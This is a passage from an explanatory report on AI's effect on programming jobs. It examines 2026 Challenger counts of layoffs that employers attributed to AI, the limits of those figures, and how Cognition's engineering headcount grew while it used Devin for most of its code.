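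Hiring can also fall without job losses. If 20 of a company's 100 engineers leave each year, it has to hire 20 to stay the same size. If people become nervous about the market and only 10 leave, it hires half as many and still employs 100. For a graduate looking for a first job, the effect is still much the same as a cut.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the firm's count, puts the number of cuts attributed to AI from January to November 2026 at 142,393. That is 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The report lists the technology companies Block, Snap and Atlassian among the employers that cited AI.

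In November, employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that "what is different is who is citing it", because consumer goods makers and insurers had joined the technology companies. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) supports this, counting 6,949 technology cuts that month for all reasons. Even if all of those were attributed to AI, at least two-thirds of the AI-related cuts came from other industries, so many of the people affected were probably not programmers.

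Technology companies have still announced more job cuts this year than any other industry, at 178,450, up 16%. That figure includes salespeople, recruiters and managers as well as engineers. Cuts across all industries fell by 41%, but more than half of that drop came from government, where cuts were exceptionally high in 2025. The total therefore isn't good evidence that private employers are keeping more of their staff.

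The main weakness of the AI figures is that employers choose which reason to give. A company that hired too many people or sold too little may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient. It may also cut staff to pay for AI before AI can do the work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast that a plan for such cuts must name the work AI changes. Some employers may also hide AI's role to avoid criticism, so the count could be too high or too low. The count also covers planned layoffs rather than completed ones, and Procter & Gamble's, for example, would be spread over the years to 2030.

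### Cognition's own hiring

Cognition has added engineers while using Devin for most of its code. Wu told Cheeky Pint that the company had about 35 people just before it bought Windsurf in July 2025, 19 of them in what it calls core engineering. A few weeks after the purchase, core engineering had 30 to 35 people. Total headcount had grown much more than core engineering, because Google had hired Windsurf's core research and product engineers and most of the remaining staff worked in areas such as sales, finance and customer support.

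Some Windsurf staff then left. Cognition had offered a buyout to staff who didn't want to join a company that expects long hours and weekend work, and Wu said that only a small fraction accepted. Neither these departures nor the moves to Google are evidence that Devin replaced anyone.

Cognition's engineering team has probably grown since. Wu has told Anthropic that roughly 50 to 70 engineers work on adapting Devin to new models, though that number may include former Windsurf engineers whom he didn't count as core staff. By September 2026 Cognition had opened six offices in a year, in Washington, Tokyo, Singapore, London, São Paulo and Madrid, and was still recruiting. It didn't give a headcount in its September funding post.

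Cognition's run-rate revenue rose about ninefold between its purchase of Windsurf and December 2026, from about $155 million for the two businesses combined to over $1.4 billion. If its core engineering team of 30 to 35 people had also grown ninefold, it would now have around 300.

Cognition also hires unusual engineers. Of its first 35 or so employees, 21 had already founded a company, and applicants have to build their own version of Devin in about eight hours. Wu says that knowing the details of a programming language matters less than understanding technical concepts and having a good sense of what to build. Few people looking for a first programming job would pass that test, so Cognition's growth creates few jobs for entry-level programmers, the group whose job prospects have worsened the most. Its growth is also weak evidence about programmers' jobs in general, because Cognition could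 keep adding engineers while its customers and their contractors employ fewer.
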